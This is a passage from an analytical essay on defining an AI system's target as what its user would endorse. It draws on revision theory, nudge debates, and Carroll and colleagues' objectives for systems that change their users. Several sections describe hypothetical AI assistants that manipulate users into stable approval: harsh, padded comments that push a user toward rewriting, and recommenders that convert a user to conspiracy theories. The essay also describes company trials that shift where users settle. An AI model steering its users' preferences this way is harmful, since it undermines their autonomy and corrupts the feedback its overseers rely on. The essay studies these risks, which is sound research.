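| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Start at 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The curve has three fixed points, near 0.02, 0.5 and 0.98. Each round roughly doubles a small deviation from the middle point, as on the falling curve. The slope at the outer two is about 0.17, so each round removes most of a small deviation from them. Two users could have identical curves but assistants that start by rewriting 49% and 51% of their drafts. At three months per round, after two years the first user's assistant would rewrite about 2% of her drafts and the second's about 98%, and each user would approve of her own arrangement.

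A rising curve does not always have this effect. With 3 in place of the 8 in the formula, r(q) rises only from 0.18 to 0.82, and the graded rule leads to 0.5 from every start. (This formula has three fixed points only when that number is above 4.) The yes-or-no rule still gives two self-confirming answers on the gentler curve, because it responds to 82% endorsement by rewriting everything. So a designer who chooses the yes-or-no rule can create the problem for a user who would not have it under the graded rule.

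Temporary changes can have permanent effects. Suppose a user has settled at having 2% of her drafts rewritten, and the company offers a free trial in which the assistant rewrites 60% until she has adjusted. When the trial ends, she would endorse rewriting 69%. If the assistant then follows the graded rule, the share rises to 82%, then 93%, and ends near 98%. A trial at 40% would have no lasting effect, because the share would fall back to 2%. A company that knows the curve could therefore choose the share at which its users settle, without acting against their current endorsement once the trial is over.

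### Who supplies the starting hypothesis

The truth-teller has the same two-sided character, and Löwe notes that we have no way to find out which of its two values is correct. Yaqūb's objection to Gupta and Belnap, that revision needs an initial list of truths, therefore matters more here than it did for Plato. Neither side claims that one initial list is correct, but they disagree about what the facts must determine. For Gupta and Belnap, the facts need only fix the revision rule, while Yaqūb wants them to fix the status of each sentence. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, he is committed to the view that a particular revision sequence determines that status, and a sequence depends on its starting hypothesis as well as on the ground model.

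On Gupta and Belnap's view, the facts about the user and the designer's rule give "what she would endorse" a complete meaning, but that meaning consists of only two conditionals: she endorses rewriting if the writing assistant rewrites, and she doesn't if it comments. Neither settles whether she endorses rewriting, so a designer who makes commenting the default adds something to the target. The company can tell her that she will approve of comments once she has lived with them, but not that comments are what she would endorse, because it could have said the same about rewriting.

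On Yaqūb's view, the target yields no verdicts until someone posits a hypothesis, and the default setting supplies one. Two companies could sell the same user assistants with the same written goal but opposite defaults, and one assistant's target would then be rewriting while the other's would be commenting. Because the default would help define the target, the company would have to defend the default as carefully as the wording of the goal.

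Yaqūb's account fits an assistant already in use, since its user goes through only one sequence, with one starting point. But the account also makes it easy for a company to present the designer's choice as the user's own, because the company could truthfully say that its assistant does what she endorses. That claim is harder to defend on Gupta and Belnap's account, which gives designers a good reason to prefer their account. On both accounts, the facts about the user do not justify the default, and any rule for choosing between the fixed points needs some other justification.

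The order of revision can also act as a default. A user might want to stay in practice with either emails or reports but not care which. She then endorses the assistant rewriting her emails exactly when it leaves her reports alone, and vice versa, which is the pattern of Löwe's two sentences that each read "the other is false". If the first digit stands for emails, the second for reports, and 1 means the assistant rewrites them, then 10 and 01 stay the same under revision, while 00 and 11 alternate. An assistant that starts at 00 and revises one habit at a time avoids the alternation, but it ends up rewriting whichever kind of text the designer put first.

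### "As judged by themselves"

Economists and lawyers have argued over the same difficulty in the theory of nudges. A *nudge* steers people towards an option without removing the others, for example by making it the default. In their 2008 book *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein wrote that they wanted to "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". Choice architects, the people who design nudges, are supposed to defer to the judgement of the person they nudge, much as an AI with an endorsement-based target is supposed to defer to its principal.

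Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, objected that the book switches between two readings of this test. On one reading, people's judgements are the choices they would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Economists call these *latent preferences*. Sugden argues that nobody has shown that people have such preferences, or that the preferences would be stable. In Thaler and Sunstein's cafeteria example, customers choose different food when the director changes the display. If the display would also affect customers who made no errors, the director can't use latent preferences to choose a display.

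On the other reading, people's judgements are the preferences they acknowledge even when they fail to act on them. Thaler once took a bowl of cashew nuts away from his dinner guests, who were spoiling their appetites, and they thanked him. Sugden accepts that the test makes sense here but thinks it applies to far fewer cases than the book's argument requires.

"What she would endorse on reflection" is close to the first reading, so Sugden's criticism applies to it too. Reflection helps if it brings the user to the same verdict whichever habit she has been living with. If her considered verdict also depends on the habit, asking her to think longer won't settle the question.

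Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'*, replied with invented examples. Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medication but sometimes forgets, so he welcomes his doctor's reminders. His verdict is the same before and after the nudge. Mary's case is harder. In one world she is automatically enrolled in a cheap "Bronze" health plan, prefers it and has no interest in switching. In another she is automatically enrolled in an expensive "Gold" plan with better coverage, and prefers that. Sunstein grants that the test doesn't tell the choice architect which plan to make the default. He sees no way to avoid "at least some kind of welfarist analysis", meaning a direct inquiry into how well off Mary would be in each world. He also suggests looking at what informed people select when they must choose actively.

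He argues that the test still rules out some options. Gretchen used to enjoy high-calorie lunches. Her employer rearranged the cafeteria, and now she chooses salad and enjoys that. If she disliked the salad, the nudge would fail the test. In revision theory's terms, the test excludes whatever is not a fixed point. For the user on the S-shaped curve, it excludes rewriting 70% of her drafts but permits both 2% and 98%.

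In an example of Sunstein's, Jonathan liked to talk on the phone while driving until a set of vivid warnings made him stop. Now he can't imagine why anyone would do it. His approval follows the nudge, as Mary's does, but it would be odd to give his earlier and later judgments equal weight, because driving while on the phone is dangerous and he now understands that. It matters whether such a change comes from learning or from damage, and a response curve does not show which.

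*'Better off, as judged by themselves'* (Sugden, 2017) states the circle directly. Thomas has to decide about an operation, and his preference depends on whether his doctor emphasises the risks of having it or of refusing it. His judgement about what makes him better off depends on the context, so it "cannot be used to determine the context in which he should choose". Sugden also denies that the nudge changes Thomas's preferences, because he thinks Thomas has one set of preferences that leads to different choices in different contexts. It helps to read the S-shaped curve the same way. The whole curve describes one user, who doesn't change, and q is the context the assistant puts her in.

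Sugden adds that approval after a nudge may not last. Shortly before the operation, Thomas might read a website that presents the facts the other way, and wish he had refused. For the assistant, this suggests a test in which the designer shows a contented user one of her old drafts, or an account from someone who went back to writing alone, and sees whether she still approves. The test would expose approval that depends on how the facts were presented. It would be less useful if she had lost a skill, because reading about other people's writing would not restore it.

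Sunstein and Sugden also disagreed about how often people acknowledge a failure of self-control. This matters for the assistant because a user who requests rewrites every evening but wishes she didn't still gives the designer a judgment distinct from her habit. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, and 70% agreed. Sugden replied that it was very easy to agree, because the question covered any issue, however small, in any part of life. He suggested counting how many people use tools that restrain them, and cited a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, where a "panic button" led to about 3,000 locked accounts a week. A designer could offer a similar lock on rewriting, but a user who has settled at 98% would never use it because she has no wish to resist.

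One can reject latent preferences and still defend nudges. *Banishing the inner econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* agrees that people construct their preferences when they face a choice, and defends a standard other than latent preferences for judging whether they choose badly. It is harder to adopt another standard for an endorsement-based target, because its purpose was to make the principal's own approval the standard.

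### Sour grapes and vampires

Jon Elster's 1983 book *Sour Grapes* is about preferences that adapt to what is available. Its title comes from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Elster distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to want less, because the fox doesn't notice his change of mind. A user who can no longer start a page alone may decide in the same way that writing their own drafts was never worth the trouble.

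Adaptation can operate at both fixed points, so the designer has reason to examine the user's approval of comments as well as her approval of rewriting. A user whose assistant never rewrites may decide that she wouldn't have liked the rewritten texts anyway.

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) raises a problem that arises even without self-deception. Her best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. Those who have accepted say they love it, but you can't know what being a vampire is like until you become one, and by then you will judge it by a vampire's preferences. Paul suggests that people facing such choices can ask whether they want to discover what the new life and its preferences would be like.

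The writing assistant is a milder case because an adult user has already written alone, so she knows what one of the two lives is like. She could still be asked Paul's question in January. If she says she is curious and willing to be changed, the assistant has her permission to start rewriting. But she hasn't yet endorsed rewriting as a lasting practice, and she may want to set an end date for the experiment.

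### Manipulation that produces stable approval

The main objection to treating stability as a mark of a good target is that manipulated approval can be stable. Sunstein acknowledges this worry by quoting the end of Orwell's *1984*, "He loved Big Brother". By then Winston Smith approves of the Party, and his approval persists as the Party continues to rule, so it is a fixed point. Sunstein replies that if we care about people's subjective welfare, it is highly relevant whether they approve afterwards. That is true, but their approval may not be enough to show that the target is good.

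An assistant could do something similar on a smaller scale by praising every text it rewrites and finding fault with every sentence the user writes herself. After a year she would sincerely endorse the rewriting and continue to endorse it.

The best reply is that revision theory requires more than a fixed point, because a categorical verdict must be the same from every starting hypothesis. If the assistant had begun with honest comments, this user would have come to prefer them. Her approval of rewriting is therefore not categorical, and the target does not require the assistant to rewrite. This reply succeeds whenever the manipulation depends on the habit it promotes, and a designer who interviewed only current users would miss such cases.

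Now suppose the assistant can produce approval from any starting point. When it is supposed to only comment, its comments run to several pages, dwell on her weakest sentences and mention how quickly it could fix them. She would then endorse rewriting for 95% of her drafts at q = 0 and for 98% at q = 1. Under the yes-or-no rule, her endorsement of rewriting in general is categorical. Another user, who has an honest assistant and just hates polishing, could have the same two percentages, and her endorsement would be categorical too. The revision rule uses only their verdicts, not how they came about, so it can't distinguish the two users.

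A defender can answer that the designer asked about too few behaviours. Steering the user's opinion is also a behaviour, so the user should judge it separately. Let R be rewriting and M be steering. Suppose that without steering, the user approves of whichever habit the assistant has and rejects M, and that with steering, she approves of both R and M. The first digit stands for R and the second for M.

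| Start | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 01 | 11 | 11 |
| 11 | 11 | 11 |

Neither R nor M is categorical, because 00 and 11 are both fixed points. The earlier test went wrong because the assistant steered her in every run, which limited the test to the last two rows, where R always ends at 1. So the reply works if the hypotheses cover every way the system influences the principal, and if the system actually refrains when a hypothesis requires it to. Orwell's Party tortures Winston because he disapproves, and therefore fails the second condition.

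For a powerful system, even the first condition is hard to meet. The assistant has to write some comments, and if it can predict how each possible comment will affect her, it can't choose one without influencing what she will approve of. "No steering" would have to mean something like "the comments a good editor would write with no interest in the outcome". That is a reasonable standard, but it doesn't come from her endorsement, and whoever writes it down decides which kinds of influence are legitimate. A categorical verdict is therefore only as trustworthy as the list of behaviours behind it. (Whether training would reward a system for steering its users is a separate question.)

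The lack of a categorical verdict doesn't prove manipulation either. Jonathan's verdict on phoning while driving depends on whether he received the warnings, but they made him better off.

### When a model endorses its own training text

The same problem arises when a developer asks an AI model whether it approves of the values it was trained on. Claude's constitution "directly shapes Claude's behavior", according to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026). The constitution explains its reasons at length because Anthropic wants Claude to understand them and ideally agree with them. Several Claude models also contributed to the text.

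If this training works, Claude will endorse the constitution. It would probably also have endorsed a somewhat different constitution if Anthropic had trained it on that one. If so, its endorsement is like the truth-teller. In the January 2026 text, Anthropic acknowledged that training on the document shapes Claude's endorsement of it, so the company did not treat that endorsement as strong evidence that it had got things right.

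A trained model's endorsement of a constitution can be weak evidence that the constitution is good. Suppose the model has a 95% chance of endorsing a good constitution and a 90% chance of endorsing a flawed one. Someone who thinks the constitution is equally likely to be good or flawed should raise her confidence that it is good from 50% to only about 51% if the model endorses it, and lower it to about 33% if the model objects. An objection is more informative because training made it unlikely.

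The same reasoning applies to the writing assistant. A user who has had her drafts rewritten for years will probably approve of rewriting whether or not it is good for her, so the designer learns little from her approval. If she asks for comments instead, despite those years of rewriting, the designer learns much more.

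## Choosing among several self-consistent outcomes

Suppose the writing assistant has three possible habits instead of two. It can rewrite the user's drafts (A), explain how she could improve them (B), or only correct her spelling (C). Each habit would change her, so four versions of her, which philosophers call *selves*, might have a say. These are the user in January, before she starts, and the users she would become under A, B and C. In this invented table, each self rates each habit out of 10.

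| | Rewriting (A) | Coaching (B) | Spelling only (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial self | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Self that A produces | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Self that B produces | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Self that C produces | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 20 | 21 | 19 |

A person who adopts any of the three habits comes to rate that habit highest. All three are therefore *self-consistent outcomes*, meaning that the behaviour gives the person preferences that lead them to endorse it. Several such outcomes can arise when acting on an endorsement creates that endorsement. Revision then never moves away from the habit it starts with, so the designer needs another rule to choose among them.

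The initial self would choose C. A designer who wants the user to end up as satisfied as possible would choose A, because the user would then rate the assistant's habit at 9 instead of 7 or 6. A designer who adds up the ratings of all four selves would choose B. All three choices are based on the same facts about the user.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) compares eight definitions of alignment for cases like this and finds a flaw in each. Several of the rules below correspond to those definitions. In the formulas, u₀(x) is the initial self's rating of habit x, and uₓ(y) is the rating of habit y by the self that habit x produces.

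### The first self and the last

The simplest rule picks the habit the user initially prefers, the one with the highest u₀(x). Like any target tied to an earlier judgement, it is safe from the assistant's influence but ignores what she would learn from experience. It also ignores how her life turns out, so it would still choose C even if the self that C produces rated C at 1 and the other habits at 0.

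The final satisfaction rule picks the habit with the highest uₓ(x). The argument for it is that the later self knows from experience what the habit is like. But the rule rewards an assistant for making its user easy to please. If some fourth habit left her so undemanding that she rated it 10, the rule would choose that habit regardless of its other effects on her.

Economists have a related rule for people whose expectations affect what they want. In Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin's 2006 model, people compare what they get with what they expected, and losses count more than equal gains. Suppose a pair of shoes is worth $90 to a shopper and costs $100, and losses count twice as much as gains. If she expects to buy the shoes, buying gives her 90 − 100 = −10. Leaving without them gives her −180 for the lost shoes and +100 for the money saved, for a total of −80, so she buys. If she expects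 to leave without them, leaving gives her 0. Buying gives her −10, plus 90 for the unexpected shoes, minus 200 for the unexpected expense, for a total of −120, so she leaves.

Both plans are self-consistent, and Kőszegi and Rabin call each of them a *personal equilibrium*. The *preferred* personal equilibrium is the one that gives her the most utility when she expects it. Here she should plan to leave, which gives her 0 rather than −10.

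For the writing assistant, the corresponding rule picks the highest uₓ(x) among the self-consistent habits, which is again A. This rule differs from final satisfaction only when the top-scoring habit is not self-consistent. If a fourth habit produced a self who rated it 9.5 but coaching 10, final satisfaction would choose the fourth habit and the economists' rule would exclude it. The economists' rule is more convincing for the shopper than for the assistant's user, because the shoes are worth $90 to the shopper throughout and she can compare both plans before she leaves home. The 9 and the 7 in the table come from selves who value different things, and the user has no neutral moment at which to compare them.

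### Weighing the selves

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes that a person facing a choice that will change her values should use her current beliefs about what will happen, but judge the results by a weighted average of the values of her past, present and future selves. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he explains that he wrote the book after spending a long time deciding whether to adopt a child. His present values might favour staying childless while his values as a parent would favour having adopted, so he suggests treating himself as a collective whose members disagree.

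The rule picks the habit with the highest w₀u₀(x) + w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + …, where each w is the weight of one self. It is attractive because no self dictates to the others. With four equal weights, it picks B, which has the highest total in the table, although choosing by the first self's preferences or by final satisfaction would give a different habit.

That result depends on counting selves who will never exist. If the assistant rewrites, the user never becomes the self that coaching would have produced. If we count only the selves she would actually have and weight them equally, A averages (4 + 9)/2 = 6.5 and B and C average 6 each, so A wins. One reason to count the merely possible selves is that otherwise each habit scores higher by producing a self who favors it. But a self who never exists has no life that could go badly, which is a reason not to count it.

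The result also depends on the weights. If all four selves count but the initial self gets more than three times the weight of each of the others, C scores highest. If she gets no weight, A and B tie at 16. Carroll and colleagues consider Pettigrew's framework a significant step forward, but they note that it is unclear how to choose the weights in practice, and that someone who reassesses them at every decision may make inconsistent plans.

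Adding ratings also assumes that a point means the same to every self. Suppose the self that B produces just uses larger numbers than the others, and halving her ratings corrects for this. The totals become 19, 17.5 and 17, and A wins. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise the deeper objection that using utility numbers ignores the possibility that some values have no common measure. A user who cares about saving time and about sounding like herself may have no way to measure one against the other, and she would have to invent one to give a rating out of 10.

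### Agreement, and life without the assistant

A more cautious designer might keep an existing arrangement n unless every self i rates the new habit x at least as highly, so that uᵢ(x) ≥ uᵢ(n). No change would then leave any self worse off by her own standards. But in the table this rule never permits a change. If the user already has spelling correction, the self that C produces vetoes both alternatives. If she already has rewriting, the self that A produces does the same. In general, when the existing arrangement is self-consistent and the self it produces strictly prefers it, unanimity preserves it. The rule therefore favours whichever product the user happened to try first.

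Pettigrew's *Nudging for Changing Selves* (2022) proposes a less demanding test for nudges. It responds to L. A. Paul and Sunstein's worry that a nudge can pass the "as judged by themselves" test merely because it changed people's values. As Carroll and colleagues summarise Pettigrew's test, the person should judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. She makes both judgements using her "global" utilities, which give some weight to her values at other times.

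Whether rewriting passes the test depends on how much weight the user gives her future self. Suppose the assistant only corrects spelling at present. Rewriting fails on her January values alone, since she rates it 4 and spelling correction 6. If she gives equal weight to the self she would become, rewriting scores 6.5 and spelling correction 6, so rewriting passes beforehand, and with the same weights it also passes afterwards. It passes whenever the future self's weight is above 40%. A user who defers moderately to her future self would thus approve of rewriting at both times, even if the assistant produced her later rating of 9 by flattering her.

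Another rule picks the highest uₙ(x), where n is now the self the user would have become without any assistant. This lets the judging self develop without the assistant's influence. However, the choice then depends on how her life would have gone. The rule selects B if she would have taken a writing course and ended up much like the self that coaching produces, but A if she would have taken a job full of standard letters and come to resemble the self that rewriting produces. The rule also doesn't count it as a benefit if the assistant helps her judge better than she would have alone. And once all her colleagues use writing assistants, it is hard to say what her life would have been like without the influence of those assistants.

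### Eight objectives for a system that changes its user

Reinforcement learning, a method of training AI systems by reward, usually represents a task as a *Markov decision process*. At each step the system observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. It learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest expected total reward. The function that assigns the rewards stays the same throughout.

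Carroll and colleagues let it change. Their *dynamic reward Markov decision process* has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world;
- Θ, the person's possible "cognitive states", which cover anything that affects her evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions;
- A, the system's possible actions;
- T(s′, θ′ given s, θ, a), the probability that action a leads from state s and cognitive state θ to s′ and θ′;
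- R_θ, a family of reward functions, one for each cognitive state θ.

Each self can evaluate any step, including steps when the person has become a different self. For example, a user who has not yet tried rewriting can judge a future in which she happily depends on it. The process is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best according to every self the person could become. The three-habit example is ambiguous in this sense.

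To remove the ambiguity, the designer has to say whose evaluations count. Let rₜ(θ) be the reward that self θ gives to step t, θₜ the person's actual self at that step, and H the number of steps. In the eight objectives below, each sum runs over all the steps and stands for its expected value.

| Objective | What the system maximises |
|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ rₜ(θₜ): the current self judges each step |
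| Final reward | Σ rₜ(θ_H): the last self judges every step |
| Initial reward | Σ rₜ(θ₀): the first self judges every step |
| Natural shifts reward | Σ rₜ(θ), averaged at each step over the selves she might have been if the system had done nothing |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ rₜ(θₜ), using only policies that leave her development as it would have been without the system |
| Myopic reward | rₜ(θₜ) for the next step only |
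| Privileged reward | Σ rₜ(θ*), where θ* is one self that the designer has chosen |
| ParetoUD | No single sum: every self must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction, and no other such policy may be better for one self and at least as good for the rest |

("UD" stands for "unambiguously desirable".) Many existing methods resemble one of these. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning collect clicks as they happen, which is close to real-time reward. In the standard training of chatbots on human feedback, people compare finished answers, which resembles final reward, or myopic reward if each answer counts as a separate step. Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition is a privileged reward in which the chosen self is one that nobody can become. Carroll and colleagues note that these matches depend on simplifying assumptions.

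In the three-habit example, suppose the user takes a month to change. Over H months, rewriting earns a real-time reward of 4 + 9(H − 1), coaching earns 5 + 7(H − 1) and spelling correction earns 6H. Spelling correction is best for a single month, while rewriting is best from two months onward. A designer could therefore change the user's future by changing the planning period.

Four of their small examples show how the objectives differ. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, but if the system shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. Derek, whom they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, longs to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy, and with the system's encouragement he would become one and hate it. A reader enjoys clickbait at first but becomes disillusioned with all the recommendations. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but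 she is glad of the nudges once she has exercised.

| Objective | Bob | Derek | Reader | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Influence | Inaction | News, with clickbait at the last step | Nudge |
| Final | Influence | Influence until the last step | News | Nudge |
| Initial | Inaction | Influence | Clickbait | Inaction |
| Natural shifts | Inaction | Influence | Clickbait | Inaction |
| Constrained real-time | Inaction | Inaction | News | Inaction |
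| Myopic | Inaction | Influence | Clickbait | Inaction |
| Privileged | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* |
| ParetoUD | Inaction | Inaction | News | Inaction |

For Bob, the first exposure loses 100 points, because he still hates it. Each later exposure earns 100, whereas leaving him alone earns 10 per step. Leaving him alone therefore earns more over two steps (20 points against 0), but converting him earns more over three (100 against 30). Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two selves and an irreversible change from the first to the second. If the second self can reach a higher average reward than the first ever could, causing the change earns more real-time reward once the horizon is long enough, because the loss from the change happens only once while the gain keeps growing.

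Shortening the horizon doesn't reliably solve the problem. It prevents slow forms of influence and removes the incentive for others, but it also makes the system ignore long-term harms, which is why the myopic system shows the reader clickbait.

Derek's case is more surprising because a system that serves his initial preferences has reason to change them. His initial self wants a life that would give him different preferences. Under initial reward, the system keeps encouraging him for as long as it runs, even after he comes to rate each step at −10. If Bob had already been a conspiracy theorist when the system started, the same objective would have kept him one. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

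Defenders of real-time reward might object that Bob's ratings are wrong. If he dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, his initial self should rate the first exposure far below −100, in proportion to the years at stake. But the converted Bob may then raise his own ratings in response, the initial Bob may lower his again, and so on without end. A designer who adds up the ratings of a user's selves faces the same problem, because each self has a reason to exaggerate.

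Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk causing unwanted influence or are impractically cautious, and that a straightforward solution may not exist. Their examples show that an objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people. The evidence for excessive caution is thinner. Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD lead to inaction or ordinary news in all four cases, and Carroll and colleagues mark those outcomes as at least roughly acceptable each time, even for Diana. The drawback of caution is clearer for tutors and therapy chatbots, whose purpose is to change people. A tutor under constrained real-time reward couldn't teach anything that altered how the pupil evaluates things.

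Under ParetoUD, the tutor could teach if every self agreed, but a policy that every self prefers can still involve some dubious influence. In a fifth example, Charlie always drinks one unit of water a day less than he aims for, so he aims for two and drinks one. The system can make him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three, and so drink two. The ParetoUD policy does this because every version of Charlie would rather he drank two units than one. Each version judges the options at his own level of anxiety, so none compares being anxious with not being anxious. Carroll and colleagues list as a limitation that reward functions in their formalism cannot directly evaluate a change from one self to another.

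### Whether the change was legitimate

In one example, a system draws Bob into conspiracy theories. In another, a trainer gets Diana to exercise. The two examples have the same mathematical structure, with identical ratings and transitions. Many people would say that the trainer should act and the system should not, but no rule that uses only the ratings and transitions can give both answers. A designer who shares these intuitions has to look at how the change came about.

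A rule of this kind first lists the habits that change the user in a legitimate way, then applies another rule to that list, because legitimacy alone rarely settles the choice. If rewriting reaches its score of 9 by letting her lose a skill without noticing, the designer can remove it from the list. Choosing by final satisfaction then selects coaching, which scores 7. If the designer also removed coaching, only C would remain.

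Illegitimate change is also hard to define. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) observes that a person's values can change because of outside forces, from within, or without any particular trigger. He writes that philosophers had hardly considered what such changes mean for autonomy. An outside cause can't by itself make a change illegitimate, since good coaching is an outside cause too.

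Work since 2024 has come closer to this question. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines which judgements an AI system should follow when a person's moral judgements change over time. It distinguishes legitimate changes, which a system should take into account, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. A person's later judgements may reflect well-formed preferences, or she may have stopped considering all the information in front of her. To tell which, a developer needs to know what produced the change, and training methods that are robust to noisy feedback don't provide that knowledge.

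*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the criticism to personalised assistants. A developer who builds an assistant to infer a user's current preferences and adopt them as its target is still treating those preferences as fixed. The paper cites a 2026 proposal by Kanwal and Tran to treat alignment as the problem of regulating how AI systems influence the development of preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if we judge a system only by whether it satisfies expressed preferences, we cannot distinguish one that respects people's agency from one that gains compliance by shaping what they want. Regulating influence directly would avoid that problem, but the regulator would still have to decide which influences to allow.

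### The Anchoring Problem

Of these, Lang's *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (2025) makes the most detailed attempt to distinguish acceptable changes from unacceptable ones. It considers personalised AI advisers, which help people live by their own values. Such an adviser would keep two models of its user, one of her as she is and one of her "aspirational self", the person she wants to be. Its advice would aim to narrow the gap between the two.

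The difficulty starts when the user disowns the adviser's model of who she wants to be. Lang imagines a lapsed vegetarian who asks whether to accept a meat dish from a generous host. The adviser reminds her of the vegetarian she wants to be, and she replies that she doesn't recognise that ideal. An adviser that "drops anchor" keeps to the values she started with and may ignore a real change of mind. One that "chases the horizon" adopts whatever she now says and may indulge a moment of weakness. Lang calls the choice between them the Anchoring Problem.

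He distinguishes three explanations for her reply. The model may have been wrong about her, her values may have changed, or she may still hold the old values and be making excuses. If she is sincere and knows herself well, he can tell the first two apart by her wording, since "I never believed that" suggests the model was wrong and "I no longer believe that" suggests her values changed. The third is harder to detect because an excuse can sound like a change of mind.

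In Lang's solution, "co-reasoning", the adviser asks the person it advises what she used to believe, what she felt when it gave its advice, and why the ideal no longer seems right. Both sides must give reasons, and an abrupt, large and poorly explained change needs more support than a small, well-explained one. By default the adviser backs the view she has endorsed after deliberation, but she can challenge it. The adviser treats it as evidence of weakness if she feels uneasy or feels that she is betraying her principles, and as evidence of real change if she feels distant from the old ideal. If the evidence is inconclusive, the adviser leaves its models as they are and waits for more evidence.

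This would catch a user who denounces her own writing after one bad evening, but it would work less well against the changes that rewriting tends to cause. Lang remarks that values can shift so gradually that nobody notices until some event exposes the shift. If the user cares slightly less each month about writing her own sentences, no single month brings a change large enough to need special justification. By December she feels no unease and feels quite distant from her January ideal, which by Lang's criteria suggests a real change of values. A designer could have the assistant compare her with her January self as well as with last month's, but would still have to decide what to do when many small changes add up to a large one.

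Lang also recognises an "interference problem". If people believe the adviser knows them better than they know themselves, its description of them can become a self-fulfilling prophecy. He thinks flexible measures can contain this, such as a default style that influences people as little as possible, and he points out that advertisers, friends and family already influence everyone. That may be enough for an adviser, but the problem is more serious for a target defined by endorsement, because a conversation that tests whether the principal's values have changed can also change them.

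### Asking the principal to choose the rule

A designer who doesn't want to impose a rule can ask the user which one she prefers. This restarts the circle one level up, because her answer may depend on the habit she has been living with:

E₂(ρ) =df the principal, in the state produced by a system that follows the rule selected by E₂, approves of rule ρ.

Take three of the rules from the opening example, and suppose each self judges a rule only by the habit it selects.

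| Rule in force | Habit it selects | Rule that the resulting self prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | C | Initial preferences |
| Final satisfaction | A | Final satisfaction |
| Equal-weight sum | B | Equal-weight sum |

The second circle is identical to the first. Every rule is a fixed point, so asking the user has given the designer no new information.

The revision process can settle if her views about rules don't simply follow her tastes. Suppose all four selves say that the assistant should go by her January preferences, because only those formed before it influenced her. The revision rule then returns "initial preferences" from every start, and the assistant corrects spelling. The self that rewriting would produce still rates spelling correction at 3, but she accepts the procedure, much as a voter can accept an election that her party lost.

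The verdict can be categorical even if the selves disagree. For example, the self that rewriting produces might distrust her own contentment and prefer the equal-weight sum, while the selves that B and C produce prefer initial preferences. A sequence that starts from final satisfaction then moves to the equal-weight sum, then to initial preferences, and stays there. Sequences that start from the other two rules also settle on initial preferences. But if the rewriting self favours initial preferences and the spelling self favours final satisfaction, a sequence that starts from either of those rules alternates between them forever.

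Whether real users would agree about rules is an open question. According to Carroll and colleagues, the economist David George argued in 2001 that most preference changes are first-order, meaning that they change which things a person wants, not which preferences she wants to have. A person who has taken up smoking, for example, may still wish she didn't want to smoke. He thought that even when second-order preferences also change, we can still assess a person's welfare as long as the two don't change in tandem.

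The writing assistant may well change both users' views about drafts and their views about the rules an assistant should follow. A user who has stopped caring whether her sentences are her own has little reason to mind how that happened. A designer could test for this by asking users about a case in which they have no stake, such as a navigation app that weakens its users' sense of direction. If people used to rewriting and people used to coaching recommend the same rule for the app, their views about rules probably depend less on their habits than their views about drafts do.

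One can then ask, at a third level, who decides how to combine the principal's views about rules. If all her selves agree at some level, this regress does no harm, because any method that respects unanimity returns the rule they agree on. If they disagree at every level, the designer has to make some choice without her.

Lang reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He considered letting users personalise the adviser's own method for accepting changes of value, but thinks this is self-defeating. If the adviser uses its present method to approve a new one, it gives up the authority on which it judged the new method valid. He concludes that such advisers cannot be neutral about how values change.

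The argument proves slightly less than that. A country can replace its constitution by following the old one's amendment procedure, and the new constitution remains valid after the old procedure is gone. Likewise, the old method only needs to have had authority when the adviser used it. The revision reading of "=df" also allows this, since the method at one stage determines the method at the next. A real conflict arises only if applying the new method would invalidate the way it was adopted and restore the old one, and applying the old one would then lead back to the new one. Lang is still right that the user can't choose the first method using one she has already chosen, so somebody has to supply it.

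## How far people's endorsement shifts with an AI system's behaviour

The response curves so far are invented. To measure a real one, researchers would have to give people different amounts of a behaviour, let them live with it, and then ask how much they approve of it on reflection. Most experiments on how people use AI measure other things, such as what people believe, how much they like the system or how much they rely on it. None of these is endorsement, since a user can enjoy the writing assistant, depend on it and still wish it would only comment on their writing.

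### Beliefs

The experiment closest to the writing assistant is *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant configured to argue for one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in the posts, which 500 independent judges evaluated, and the writers' answers to an attitude survey after the task. The survey does not show how long the shift lasted.

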